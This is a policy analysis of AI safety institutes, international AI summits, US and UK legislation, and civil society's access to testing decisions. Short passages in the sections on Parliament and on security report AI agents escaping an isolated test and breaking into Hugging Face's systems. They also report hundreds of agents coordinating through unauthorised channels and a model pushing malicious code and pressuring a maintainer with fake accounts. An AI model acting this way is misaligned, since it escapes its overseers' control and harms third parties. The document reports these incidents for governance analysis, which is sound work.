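The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for "very different reasons", according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris against "excessive regulation", DW (2025) reported. A British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address national security. In these explanations, neither government directly objected to inclusion, but both were moving away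 from it in their own institutes. Three days later Britain renamed its institute and dropped bias from its work.

The refusal drew strong criticism, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, but it did little immediate damage to technical cooperation. A day earlier, the Network had published the results of its second joint test, which Britain had helped lead. Australia, Canada, France and Japan signed the Paris statement and continued to work with the two countries that had not, so governments can evidently agree on how to measure a safeguard even when they disagree on a statement about whom AI should serve.

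#### New Delhi

India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the first of the series held in a developing country. One of its seven working groups focused on inclusion for social empowerment. The public could register for an exhibition and many of the sessions, which gave ordinary people more access than at any earlier summit. The outside speakers with the most prominent slots were still heads of companies, such as Sundar Pichai of Google, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

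The United States and Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year after refusing to endorse the one in Paris. The New Delhi text was easier to accept because it focused on access, skills and economic growth, and its main initiatives were voluntary. India kept the language of inclusion but asked little of governments that opposed regulation.

Civil society may have had more effect on a separate set of commitments that AI companies made in New Delhi. The companies promised to share insights from data on how people use AI and to strengthen evaluations in different languages and cultural settings. Tech Policy Press credits the language commitment to "years of research and advocacy" by language technology experts, academics and civil society. The advocates were probably not the only cause, because the Network's tests had also supported such a commitment. Still, this was a rare case in which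 the advocates wanted the same thing as the institutes and had the institutes' evidence to support them.

### How the scientific bodies choose their members

Summit texts depend partly on an agreed account of the science. The British government chose Yoshua Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report, and the British institute hosts its secretariat. Bengio's team recruits the writers for their expertise, while the advisory panel members are official nominees. The writers have final control over the content, which protects them from governments that dislike a finding.

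Civil society organisations take part in the report mainly by reviewing drafts. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation were among those that commented on the first full edition, published in January 2025. Reviewers can point out an error in a claim about discrimination or supply a missing study, but they cannot insist on a change. An organisation also needs research staff to be useful in this role.

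The United Nations designed a more formal procedure in August 2025, when the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The secretary-general issues an open call, selects candidates for their expertise and for regional and gender balance, and submits their names to the Assembly. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, and UN staff are not eligible.

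More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list of members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members include Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who has campaigned against online disinformation. No seats are reserved for civil society or affected communities, but someone who works for a rights group can apply without a government's nomination, which is not possible for the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report.

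The panel summarises evidence and may not prescribe policy. Governments discuss its findings at the Global Dialogue, which the resolution scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Civil society, companies and researchers may take part, and two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, summarise the discussion. An organisation can therefore put its concerns to nearly every government at once, but it has no vote and has to pay for its travel or find a sponsor. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue tests models, so a community that wants a model tested still needs an institute.

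### Speed against legitimacy

Advocates of small groups argue that AI changes too fast to wait for the whole world to agree on standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) sets out this argument and its drawbacks by comparing three possible groups. In this comparison, legitimacy means that many kinds of stakeholders take part and that the relevant countries endorse the result.

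| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Technical expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Seoul signatories | High | Low | High |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High |
| A globally inclusive standards body | Low | High | Low |

The inclusive example is the AI committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations. Its members include Brazil, India and Rwanda, but it usually revises a standard only every five years, and readers generally have to pay for its standards. The paper recommends using all three groups for different purposes. For instance, like-minded countries could set safety thresholds for advanced models while the global body defines common terms. Those countries could also submit their finished standards to the global body.

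The Network's record on testing supports the claim about speed. Its members ran their first joint test before the official launch and published results from two more within eight months after it. The UN took longer just to appoint a panel. Governments called for one in September 2024 and approved its members 17 months later. The Network was much slower with guidance. It promised common best practices in November 2024 and completed its first guide in July 2026. The guide draws heavily on a draft that NIST, acting alone, had written and opened to public comment. On guidance, the Network's ten like-minded members were not much faster than a single agency that consulted outsiders.

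The Seoul signatories were also less like-minded than the paper assumed. It expected them to cooperate easily because they all valued human rights and civil liberties, but two of them rejected the Paris statement nine months after Seoul. A small group can lose much of its advantage when the government of one important member changes. The published reports on the third joint test list every member of the Network except the United States, which had been its first chair.

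The low rating for legitimacy seems fair. Kenya is the only member from outside the richer countries. It wrote part of the third test, but the Australian Government does not list it among the governments at the Network's July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, where members presented that test and discussed what to do next. Membership gave Kenya a role in the testing, but not necessarily in those discussions.

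The rating for expertise is harder to accept because it counts mainly technical knowledge of AI. The institutes had plenty of that but still depended on a single evaluator for Farsi. Recognizing that a polite answer about girls' schooling leaves a prejudice unchallenged also takes expertise, and a wider group would have more of it. In this kind of testing, broader participation makes the measurements more accurate as well as more legitimate.

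Letting experts choose what to test need not take long. In Singapore's exercise on cultural bias, the experts voted on what to test and were testing models the following month. They came from nine countries, three of which belonged to the Network. The other six included India, Indonesia and Vietnam, which had no say in the Network's own tests.

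## National security testing, new names and pressure from legislators, 2026

In 2026 the American and British institutes moved closer to the centre of government and its security agencies. The American institute agreed to test unreleased models in classified settings, and the British one moved from a science ministry to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Members of Congress drafted legislation for the American institute, and British MPs publicly questioned ministers, companies and the British institute.

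### Classified testing

In May the Department of Commerce announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models for national security risks before release. The institute would work in classified environments and study versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. These versions show what a model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards. The agreements built on earlier voluntary ones, which the parties had renegotiated to support the president's AI Action Plan.

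In slides for an advisory committee in March, NIST (2026) listed what testers and companies get under its memoranda of understanding. Testers get access to models before and after release, and a waiver of the terms of service so that they can attack the models. In exchange, the institute shares its results confidentially with the developer, which helps the developer improve its safeguards. A developer can therefore fix a flaw before anyone outside knows about it.

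Other results go to government agencies. The institute chairs a taskforce on AI's risks to national security, which the Biden administration set up in November 2024. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. NIST names members including the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health, but none whose job is to enforce the laws against discrimination in hiring or housing.

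These connections gave the institute little weight in the year's biggest decisions. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis from July, describes a series of setbacks:

- In April the White House removed the institute's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started.
- In May the Department of Commerce deleted the section of its website about the three new agreements, without explanation.
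- In June the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments of models.

The department also imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The institute seems to have tested one of them days earlier, but presidential advisers and cabinet members argued over the decision largely without it. Transformer relied partly on unnamed sources. The ban on publishing was either temporary or incomplete, since NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June.

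A rights group that spent months persuading the institute to measure a harm still needed the institute to persuade others, and in the summer of 2026 the institute often could not.

### A new name for the same mission

The institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn, following President Trump's order on terminology. The mission NIST publishes under the new name closely follows the one Howard Lutnick announced in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center is still meant to focus on security risks, serve as industry's main contact and oppose foreign regulation, and its mission still does not mention discrimination or civil society.

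According to its mission statement, the institute leads "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security. The May agreements moved some of its testing into classified environments, but NIST did not update this passage. Readers who rely on it would underestimate how much of the work outsiders cannot see.

NIST's March slides are a better guide to the institute's priorities than its name. They list five areas of focus: the spread of AI through the American economy, the adoption of American AI by other countries, competition with China, the secure use of American AI, and its protection from adversaries. To fit these priorities, a person whom an AI system has treated unfairly would have to argue that such treatment hinders adoption, because people avoid technology they have reason to distrust.

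### What remains open to outsiders

In the spring, the obvious place to make that argument was the online roundtables that NIST and the White House science office planned on barriers to AI in health care, finance and education. Registration was open until the end of March. The organisers asked for examples of unsuccessful as well as successful adoption, and NIST wanted to turn the results into a roadmap of evaluation projects for the institute. A patients' organisation could have described a hospital that abandoned a system because it misread some patients' records. The example would have reached the institute while staff were choosing what to test, earlier than a comment on a finished draft would. But the organisation would have had to hear about the roundtables in time and accept that their purpose was to remove barriers to AI.

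The institute still takes public comments. It received about 400 submissions after it asked how to secure AI agents, and it planned guidelines on the subject. It is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on SP 2400-801, its draft on measuring uplift. Uplift covers any ability that a person gains from a model, not only help with weapons or hacking. A domestic violence charity could point out that this includes an abuser using a chatbot to trace a former partner, and could propose a way to test for it. The institute can reject the proposal without giving reasons, as it could with comments on its misuse guidance.

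Non-profits can also sign research agreements with the institute. OpenMined, which develops software for studying sensitive data without handing it over, has done so. In the long run, similar software might let independent researchers examine a company's records of harm without seeing users' conversations. NIST's list of research partners in March also included the AI testing organisation METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the research organisation RAND, and universities. These partners all bring technical skills or data that the institute needs, but none is there to represent people affected by AI.

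Advocacy groups also campaign from outside. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had welcomed the institute's survival in 2025, proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that the proposal came while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers. The timing suited a group that wants to influence policy on catastrophic risks. Groups concerned with housing or employment had no comparable opening, because the task force dealt with developers of advanced models.

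### What Congress would write into law

Two bills would give the institute a statutory basis. Senator Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) in February with one Republican and two Democratic colleagues. The House Science Committee unanimously approved the other bill in June, and its text appears in the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). The bills use different names for the institute, and neither uses the current one.

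| | Senate bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Security and Innovation |
| Main task | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI | Measure the risks of AI, including those to national and economic security |
| Role for outsiders | A consortium that includes civil society | Consultation with non-profits, academics and small businesses |
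| How firm that role is | The director must consult the consortium at least every three months | The director must "seek to consult" whomever the director considers appropriate |
| Yearly report to Congress | Must summarise what consortium members contributed | Must cover consultation with other agencies, but not with outsiders |
| Enforcement power | None added | None |

The Senate bill offers outsiders much more. A future director could not let the consortium lapse, as an agency can with a body it chose to set up, and Congress would learn each year what the consortium's members had done. But the bill admits only "civil society with expertise in matters relating to artificial intelligence", a condition much like the one that made it hard for a tenants' association to join in 2023. It reserves no share of the seats, and the director could satisfy the bill by appointing a few technical non-profits.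 Quarterly consultation also wouldn't oblige the director to follow the advice or explain a refusal.

Neither bill requires the institute to address discrimination. The Senate bill gives it 17 functions, including securing AI against cyberattacks, labelling AI-generated content, and listing the occupations for which the country most needs to train people, but none mentions bias or fairness. The House bill is more flexible. It directs the institute to measure risks "including" those to national and economic security, which does not rule out others, and it lets the director assess any AI system the director considers relevant. A director concerned about discrimination could use this wording to test hiring software, but the next director could stop.

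Both bills protect what companies share. Under the House text, information from a developer could not become public without the developer's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities. Suppose a company gives the institute records showing that its model marks down older job applicants. A state civil rights agency that obtained those records from the institute could not use them to regulate the company and would have to find its own evidence, probably after many people had lost jobs. The House text would make it harder for regulators to act on the institute's findings.

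The clause exists because a developer that expects its disclosures to be used against it in a lawsuit will disclose less, and the institute cannot compel it to disclose more. The Senate bill takes a milder approach. It keeps confidential material within the institute, exempts it from freedom of information requests, and lets the director publish combined figures that identify nobody. Those figures could show that several models share a flaw, but customers would not learn which ones to avoid.

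Other proposals go further. According to Transformer, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million for the institute and move it out of NIST. The institute would license independent organisations to audit models, and leading developers would have to hire one, though they could ignore its recommendations. The draft has little chance in this Congress because it would override more state law than most Democrats would accept. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, a sponsor of the Senate bill, published principles meant to address "catastrophic risks and other AI harms" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). "Other AI harms" could include discrimination, which would make the principles a better starting point for rights groups than either bill.

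### The British institute moves to the Cabinet Office

The British government moved its institute without passing a statute. On 22 July 2026 the prime minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute since 2023, and transferred the institute to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in public services. On the same day the Office for Equality and Opportunity moved from the Cabinet Office to the housing ministry, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

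The government made the two moves for separate reasons. It wanted AI policy at the centre and thought equality work belonged elsewhere. Still, officials who know how discrimination works might have shared a department with officials who can examine unreleased models. They now work in different departments, so any joint project would need two ministers to agree.

The institute gained a more direct link to the prime minister in September. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, became its vice-chair and security adviser to the prime minister's new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The taskforce exists to drive AI strategy and use AI for growth and better public services. Leung can warn it early about dangerous models. She could also tell it about unequal treatment, though the institute has had no stated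 focus on bias since 2025.

The AI Security Institute's stated mission is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" and to develop and test ways of reducing them. This wording is broad enough to cover bias as well as cyberattacks. Ministers' decisions and the research agenda set the limits on the institute's work, so a minister could bring back testing for discrimination without changing the mission.

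### Seventeen days without new models

In September the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They conclude that the institute can no longer take early access for granted, because that access has always depended on the companies' goodwill.

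In 2024, before this dispute, the Commons science committee found that the institute had lacked pre-release access to some developers' models. The committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused access, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. Naming companies would not have helped much in 2026, when the obstacle was another government.

For 17 days, the White House had more influence over what the British institute could test than anyone in Britain outside the government. British ministers could negotiate, but a British charity that wanted the latest models tested for some harm could only wait. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office announced that the institute was evaluating those models and credited work with the developers and the US government.

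Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute support the British firms that test and audit AI, and rely less on early access. The institute could help set requirements for these firms, and an accreditation body could then certify those that meet them. They acknowledge that widening the institute's mandate in this way would take a political decision. Certification might also help affected communities, because a council or hospital could hire a certified firm to check a product in use on a question the institute does not study, though it would still have to think of the question and pay for the check.

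### The October measures and the cyber bill

The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, set out new measures on the day the Cabinet Office confirmed the tests. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, began with people AI had already hurt, including victims of deepfake fraud and of tools that make fake nude images. The planned government actions he then described focused instead on using advanced AI to defend the government's own computer systems, preparing for major incidents involving AI agents, and considering stronger protection for essential services.

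The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) adds that officials would look at how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses. They would work out the details with members of Parliament, technical specialists and the operators responsible for carrying out the measures, such as hospitals and utilities. The list did not include patients, customers or staff. A nurse may notice that a system has gone wrong before the hospital's management does, but an incident scheme designed only with operators could easily leave her without a way to report it.

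The press release also described a "whole-society approach" to resilience, but it did not name unions or patient groups. If officials meant the phrase literally, both would have a good argument for joining the talks.

A few days later the government proposed its first powers over AI companies, in a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as energy and health. Elle Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run tests. Ministers could penalise companies that refused. The bill could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company depended on its model.

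Smith complained mainly about the lack of scrutiny. The government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, and she expected 26 October to be the only real chance for either House to examine it. She also feared that more rules would delay British access to foreign models. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

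Rights groups had reason to share the first complaint even if they wanted tougher rules. A government that can require tests can also choose which ones, and a longer debate would have let someone ask whether the tests could cover unequal treatment of patients. The clause probably would not reach most discrimination, since systems such as a landlord's screening software do not run essential services.

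It is unclear how much the clause would have changed the institute's position. On 18 November, MPs still listed the lack of statutory powers to access models as one of the gaps in British law.

### Parliament as a route to the institute

Although Parliament did not create the institute, it is the strongest public check on it because MPs and peers can question the minister responsible, summon witnesses and publish what they learn. Parliamentary committees cannot order changes, but by convention the government replies to their reports within two months.

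| Date in 2026 | What parliamentarians did | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Peers pressed the government for an AI safety law | No decision on a law by mid-October |
| 4 September | The chair of the science committee wrote to Narayan about escaped AI agents | A statement to Parliament three days later covered some of her questions |
| 14 September | The human rights committee called for a new law and an oversight body | No such body among the October measures |
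| 13 October | The business committee questioned developers, officials and the institute | Public evidence, and an admission that ministers had not decided how or when to act |
| 18 November | The business committee listed ten gaps in the law | A public list against which to judge the government, whose reply is due in January |

The Lords debate shows whose concerns reach Parliament easily. According to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), one speaker said that the Pope, the Archbishop of Canterbury, the head of MI5, the founders of Anthropic and military chiefs had been calling for action. Many of them may care about workers and tenants, but none is in the position of someone an algorithm has turned down for a flat.

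#### The letter about escaped agents

In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked Narayan about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. She wanted to know what companies had to report and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also objected that Matt Clifford, an organiser of the Bletchley Park summit, had taken a lobbying job at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, the state research funder. She asked for a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it.

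Narayan made his statement on 7 September, but its subject was wider than that of Onwurah's letter, and he may have planned it before she wrote. He described the incidents and the government's spending on defences in detail, but did not commit the government to new duties for developers. He also did not address Clifford's job, which a written reply to Onwurah would have had to cover.

A letter like hers can force a minister to explain a decision, and it needs no majority. An organisation outside Parliament can supply the questions if a sympathetic MP will ask them. Written questions work the same way and usually get a short answer, such as the one in 2025 that ministers would consult the public "in due course". Anyone can start a petition on Parliament's website without an MP's help, but the government replies only to petitions with at least 10,000 signatures. A small group with the same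 unusual problem is unlikely to collect that many.

#### The human rights committee

The most promising work for affected communities came from a committee of MPs and peers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) puts equality and non-discrimination first among the main risks, ahead of privacy and the right to an effective remedy. The committee also examined testing AI products before they reach the market and the difficulty of finding out what caused a violation. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reports that the committee wants an oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain, from model developers to the organisations that use the models.

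Such a body could do the work the institute gave up in 2025 without reversing that change. It could trace a biased decision from an employer back to the model and require somebody to correct it, which the institute never had the power to do. It would need access to models and people who understand them, so ministers might have to let it borrow the institute's testers.

The government had already taken a different position in April, when Narayan left discrimination to existing regulators. In July he and two other ministers gave evidence to an inquiry on AI and the workforce, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). By the end of the year, neither the inquiry nor the human rights report had led him to return work on discrimination to the institute.

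#### The business committee

The institute appeared before MPs at the hearing on 13 October, after two panels with former and current employees of AI companies. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the MPs "I cannot assure the committee" on the subject of AI escaping control. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the three panels, none of which was for people harmed by AI.

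The committee promised to use such people's experience later. Its inquiry has no end date and will test the accounts of government and industry against independent evidence and "the experience of those affected". The committee will publish calls for evidence on particular subjects rather than one general invitation. The first concerns a global convention on AI safety, a subject on which someone such as a courier with an unfair schedule may have little evidence to give.

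The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), five weeks after the hearing. The MPs praised the institute but noted that it is not a regulator. They wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the government disagree about safety. The ten gaps they identified include weak arrangements for liability and redress. They recommended a framework of digital rights as one of five approaches the government might combine.

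The first gap, Britain's lack of an agreed definition of which harms from AI are acceptable, may matter most to outsiders. The committee wants the government to set one, accountable to Parliament and informed by research, innovation and academic institutions. Scientists can estimate how often a system will fail, but they have no special authority to decide how many failures a benefit claimant should tolerate, and claimants have an interest in that decision. If ministers accept the recommendation, rights groups will be able to try to influence the definition before it reaches the institute as a list of tests.

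### The security case, and what secrecy costs

The case for a security institute was stronger in 2026 than when Britain narrowed its institute's mandate. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about a series of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute itself. One agent had used a previously unknown flaw to escape from an isolated test. In another case, hundreds of agents had coordinated for days through channels they were not meant to have. He said that standard security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. But he reported that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had been doubling every five months since late 2024, so the measures will have to improve quickly.

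An institute that works on such dangers has good reasons to keep secrets. If it published a test of whether models help with weapons, an attacker would learn which model to use and which questions to ask. Details of a software flaw are dangerous until somebody repairs it. Intelligence agencies will not tell testers what terrorists already know if the testers then publish it, and Constantin reports that MI5 has warned about AI and biological weapons. Companies would also be foolish to give a model without safeguards to people who might describe it in public.

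Outsiders cannot argue about tests they do not know exist. Suppose an association of diabetics hears that a chatbot has given its members dangerous advice about insulin, and writes to an institute to ask whether its testers had noticed. If the tests are confidential, the institute cannot answer, although a former intelligence official with a security clearance could ask the same question informally and get a reply. The association doesn't learn whether to ask for a new test, complain about an old one or go to the company, and it cannot tell afterwards whether its letter had any effect.

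An institute could keep its dangerous test questions secret and still publish the kinds of harm it tests for, the languages it uses and its reasons for leaving something out. It could also invite a few representatives of affected groups to work under the same secrecy rules as its scientists, but they could not then report back to the people they represent.

The British institute has shown that it can be open about an embarrassing incident. During one of its tests in July, an Anthropic model sent malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute stopped the work, investigated and published the results, and says no harm followed. People affected by an institute's own experiments, as the maintainer was, have an especially strong claim to an answer. A standing complaints procedure would give them one without relying on the institute's candour.

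There are also practical reasons to rely on companies' goodwill. Voluntary agreements took effect without years of debate, and they give testers help that a legal order might not, for example when a developer helps them understand a strange result. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so a British order could be hard to enforce. Transformer points to documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several weaknesses in their models but credited none to its American counterpart, which has less than a fifth of the funding.

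But an institute that needs a company's permission has a reason to avoid subjects the company dislikes. A developer gains from a private warning that its model could help a hacker, because it can fix the problem and take the credit. It gains less from learning that its model ranks women below equally qualified men, because customers might sue over past decisions. Staff can see that the second kind of test would make the next negotiation harder, even if no agreement forbids it.

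Compulsory access would remove that pressure, but outsiders might still see very little. In the EU, developers must give the AI Office their full risk reports but do not always have to publish even a summary.

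## What studies of participation show and how other public bodies include affected people

Researchers have rarely studied how AI safety institutes treat outsiders, but several studies have quantified what happens when people who build or regulate AI invite others to take part. Participants are usually consulted on details and seldom share in the decision. Some public bodies in other fields offer more, including Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether the health service in England should pay for a treatment. Like an AI safety institute, NICE has to make technical judgements using companies' confidential data, which makes it a useful comparison.

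### What participants get to decide

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues examined 80 research papers on AI systems designed with participatory methods, in fields such as education, health care and public services. They recorded why each project involved people, who took part and how, and what participants could influence. They also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors.

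| What participants could do | Projects (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Influence the user interface | 80 |
| State preferences or values, for example in a survey or interview | 68 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Influence the model itself, such as the factors it considers | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out AI as a solution | 0 |

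Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of 80 projects studied. Many interviewees had hoped to share more power but ran into deadlines, funding limits and management targets. One admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that two hours was better than nothing.

The zero in the last row partly reflects how the researchers chose the papers. They looked for papers about designing AI systems, so a project that residents had stopped at the outset would probably not have qualified. The review therefore can't show how often people manage to block a system, and it covers design projects, not institutes. But NIST followed the same pattern when it revised its misuse guidance. It accepted advice on how to manage misuse but refused to widen the scope. Singapore's exercise on cultural bias would have compared well with most of the 80 in the review, because its participants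 changed the test's categories.

Participation also tends to stop too early. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system’s entire lifecycle*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site based on fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines, found that even highly participatory projects often dissolved once a system was running, which left later changes to whoever had built or commissioned it. A group that helps write a test of AI models would likewise need a say in revising it, because a question that exposes a bias in this year's model may be useless once developers have trained the next model on it.

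*Voices in the Loop* (2026), which maps participatory AI projects, includes a project only if affected people, their representatives or front-line staff have a documented way to influence decisions. User testing alone does not count. An institute could apply this rule to its workshops by naming in each invitation a decision that participants can still change.

### Who answers a consultation

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared public consultations on AI in Australia, the United States and Colombia. Government bodies closely connected to the institutes ran the first two. Australia's industry department ran one, and the government later chose that department to house its institute. An agency in the same department as NIST ran the American consultation, which concerned models whose weights anyone can download.

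| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 510, of which 447 public | 326 | 73 |
| From individuals | 36% | 74% | 1% |
| From companies and business groups | 30% | 12% | 25% |
| From universities and research bodies | 15% | 8% | 58% |
| From non-profits and civil society | 14% | 5% | 4% |

None of the three governments advertised its consultation widely, and Aaronson and Moreno found no working feedback loop between officials and the people who had commented. Australia also held a virtual town hall with 345 participants and several smaller roundtables, but did not publish who attended.

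Aaronson and Moreno also criticise the turnout, which was below 1% of the population in each country. This standard is harsh, since 1% of Americans would be more than three million people, and no agency could answer them all. The mix of respondents is more informative. Only three of Colombia's 73 submissions came from civil society organisations. The large share of individuals among American respondents does not necessarily make that consultation more democratic, because these people had found it themselves and the anonymous ones strongly favoured open models. The study cannot show whether AI had harmed any of them, because it sorted respondents by how they described themselves.

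### Why most organisations stay away

*Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, a study by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, reports a survey that asked groups whether they tried to influence how people develop, use or regulate AI. Only 17% said they did, about a third would have liked to, and nearly half did no such work. By changing its procedures, an institute could most easily bring in the groups that wanted to take part but did not.

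Many respondents' organisations lacked money and staff who understood AI. A Nigerian respondent said that without local experts to audit AI systems, the organisation could not credibly challenge the companies and agencies using them. Forty-five percent of respondents said governments and companies did not disclose when and how they used AI, and 38% complained that developers did not explain how their systems worked. Respondents also described obstacles such as closed meetings, expensive travel, visa rules and discussions held only in English. In some countries they feared retaliation.

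Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute told CIVICUS that funders will pay for work on guardrails or on building an AI safety institute, but not for research that asks whether the police or a welfare office needs AI at all. If that is generally true, the groups that can afford to approach an institute will mostly be ones that already accept the technology. An institute that heard only from them could conclude that nobody questions whether AI is needed.

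Gálvez Callirgos (2025), in *Pathways to Inclusion*, asked 85 organisations in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia which routes to participation they used. Universities were the most common route.

- 42 worked through academic partnerships.
- 22 used forums that bring together several kinds of organisation.
- 21 ran public campaigns.
- 16 took part in government consultations.
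- 12 worked with standards bodies.
- 5 went to court.

This sample probably overstates what a small group can do, because nearly half of the organisations had more than 50 staff and some were universities. Both surveys covered AI governance in general, so they do not show how many organisations have approached an institute or how many it turned away.

### A global count of mechanisms

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for comparing 135 countries on 38 indicators. One indicator covers government mechanisms that let civil society organisations take part in AI policy or oversee it. Local researchers had to find public evidence from November 2023 to September 2025, and reviewers checked their work. African Wireless Communications' *AI is advancing faster than governments can protect people* (2026) reports that 36 countries, or 27%, had a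 mechanism in operation.

The indicator starts from a country's national AI policy, so a government can score well on it even if its institute consults nobody. Britain ranks seventh in the overall index, although no outside group has a guaranteed way to take part in its institute's work. The count also cannot show whether a mechanism changed any decision. The evidence ends in September 2025, so it excludes the EU's advisory forum, which first met in June 2026.

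### What the public wants

When Peter Kyle narrowed the British institute's mandate, he appealed to public expectations without citing a survey. Existing polls do not settle what the public expects. In July 2025 Survation questioned 2,605 British adults online for the TUC, and over half thought that the future direction of technology should be shaped democratically, with input from workers, unions and the public. The TUC has an obvious interest in that answer, and people can easily approve of democracy when a question mentions no drawbacks.

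Aaronson and Moreno cite an earlier survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries, which the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto conducted in 2023. Respondents preferred that AI companies regulate AI, yet only 21% trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. These conflicting answers suggest that many people had not thought much about the question, or that its wording strongly affected their responses.

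Neither poll asked people to choose between testing for weapons and testing for discrimination. A more useful survey would describe an institute with a fixed budget and ask people to divide the money among several kinds of test.

### Research grants as an informal channel

A grant can bring an affected group into an institute's work without a change of mandate. In May 2024 the British government announced up to £8.5 million for research on "systemic AI safety" in settings such as hospitals, workplaces and financial markets, according to its *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* put the first phase at £4 million for about 20 projects. In its call for proposals, *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, the UK AI Security Institute said it preferred teams that included experts from civil society.

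More than 300 teams applied. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* explains that over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, which a panel chaired by the chief technology officer of NCC Group, a cybersecurity company, then assessed. The institute made the final choice and announced the 20 winners in April 2025, seven weeks after Kyle dropped bias from its work.

Universities took part in 17 of the 20 winning projects. The other three went to the Alan Turing Institute, the health technology company Newton's Tree, and a partnership led by the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The list of recipients includes no union, rights group or community organisation, and no project title mentions bias or discrimination. Several projects do deal with people affected by AI, though, including one on the risks of using AI in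 local government decisions and another on models that can infer a person's location from a photograph.

At least one recipient works directly with representatives of affected people. Gina Neff's project at Queen Mary University of London, Work for AI Safety, studies how workers can spot and respond to the risks of AI in their workplaces. Claudine Tinsman, a researcher on the project, is developing ways to monitor these risks with union leaders, whom she reaches through the TUC, according to her university staff profile. In 2023, the TUC helped coordinate the open letter that asked Rishi Sunak for an equal seat at the table. A year and a half later, the TUC had no seat at the institute, but the institute was paying for research that union leaders helped to shape.

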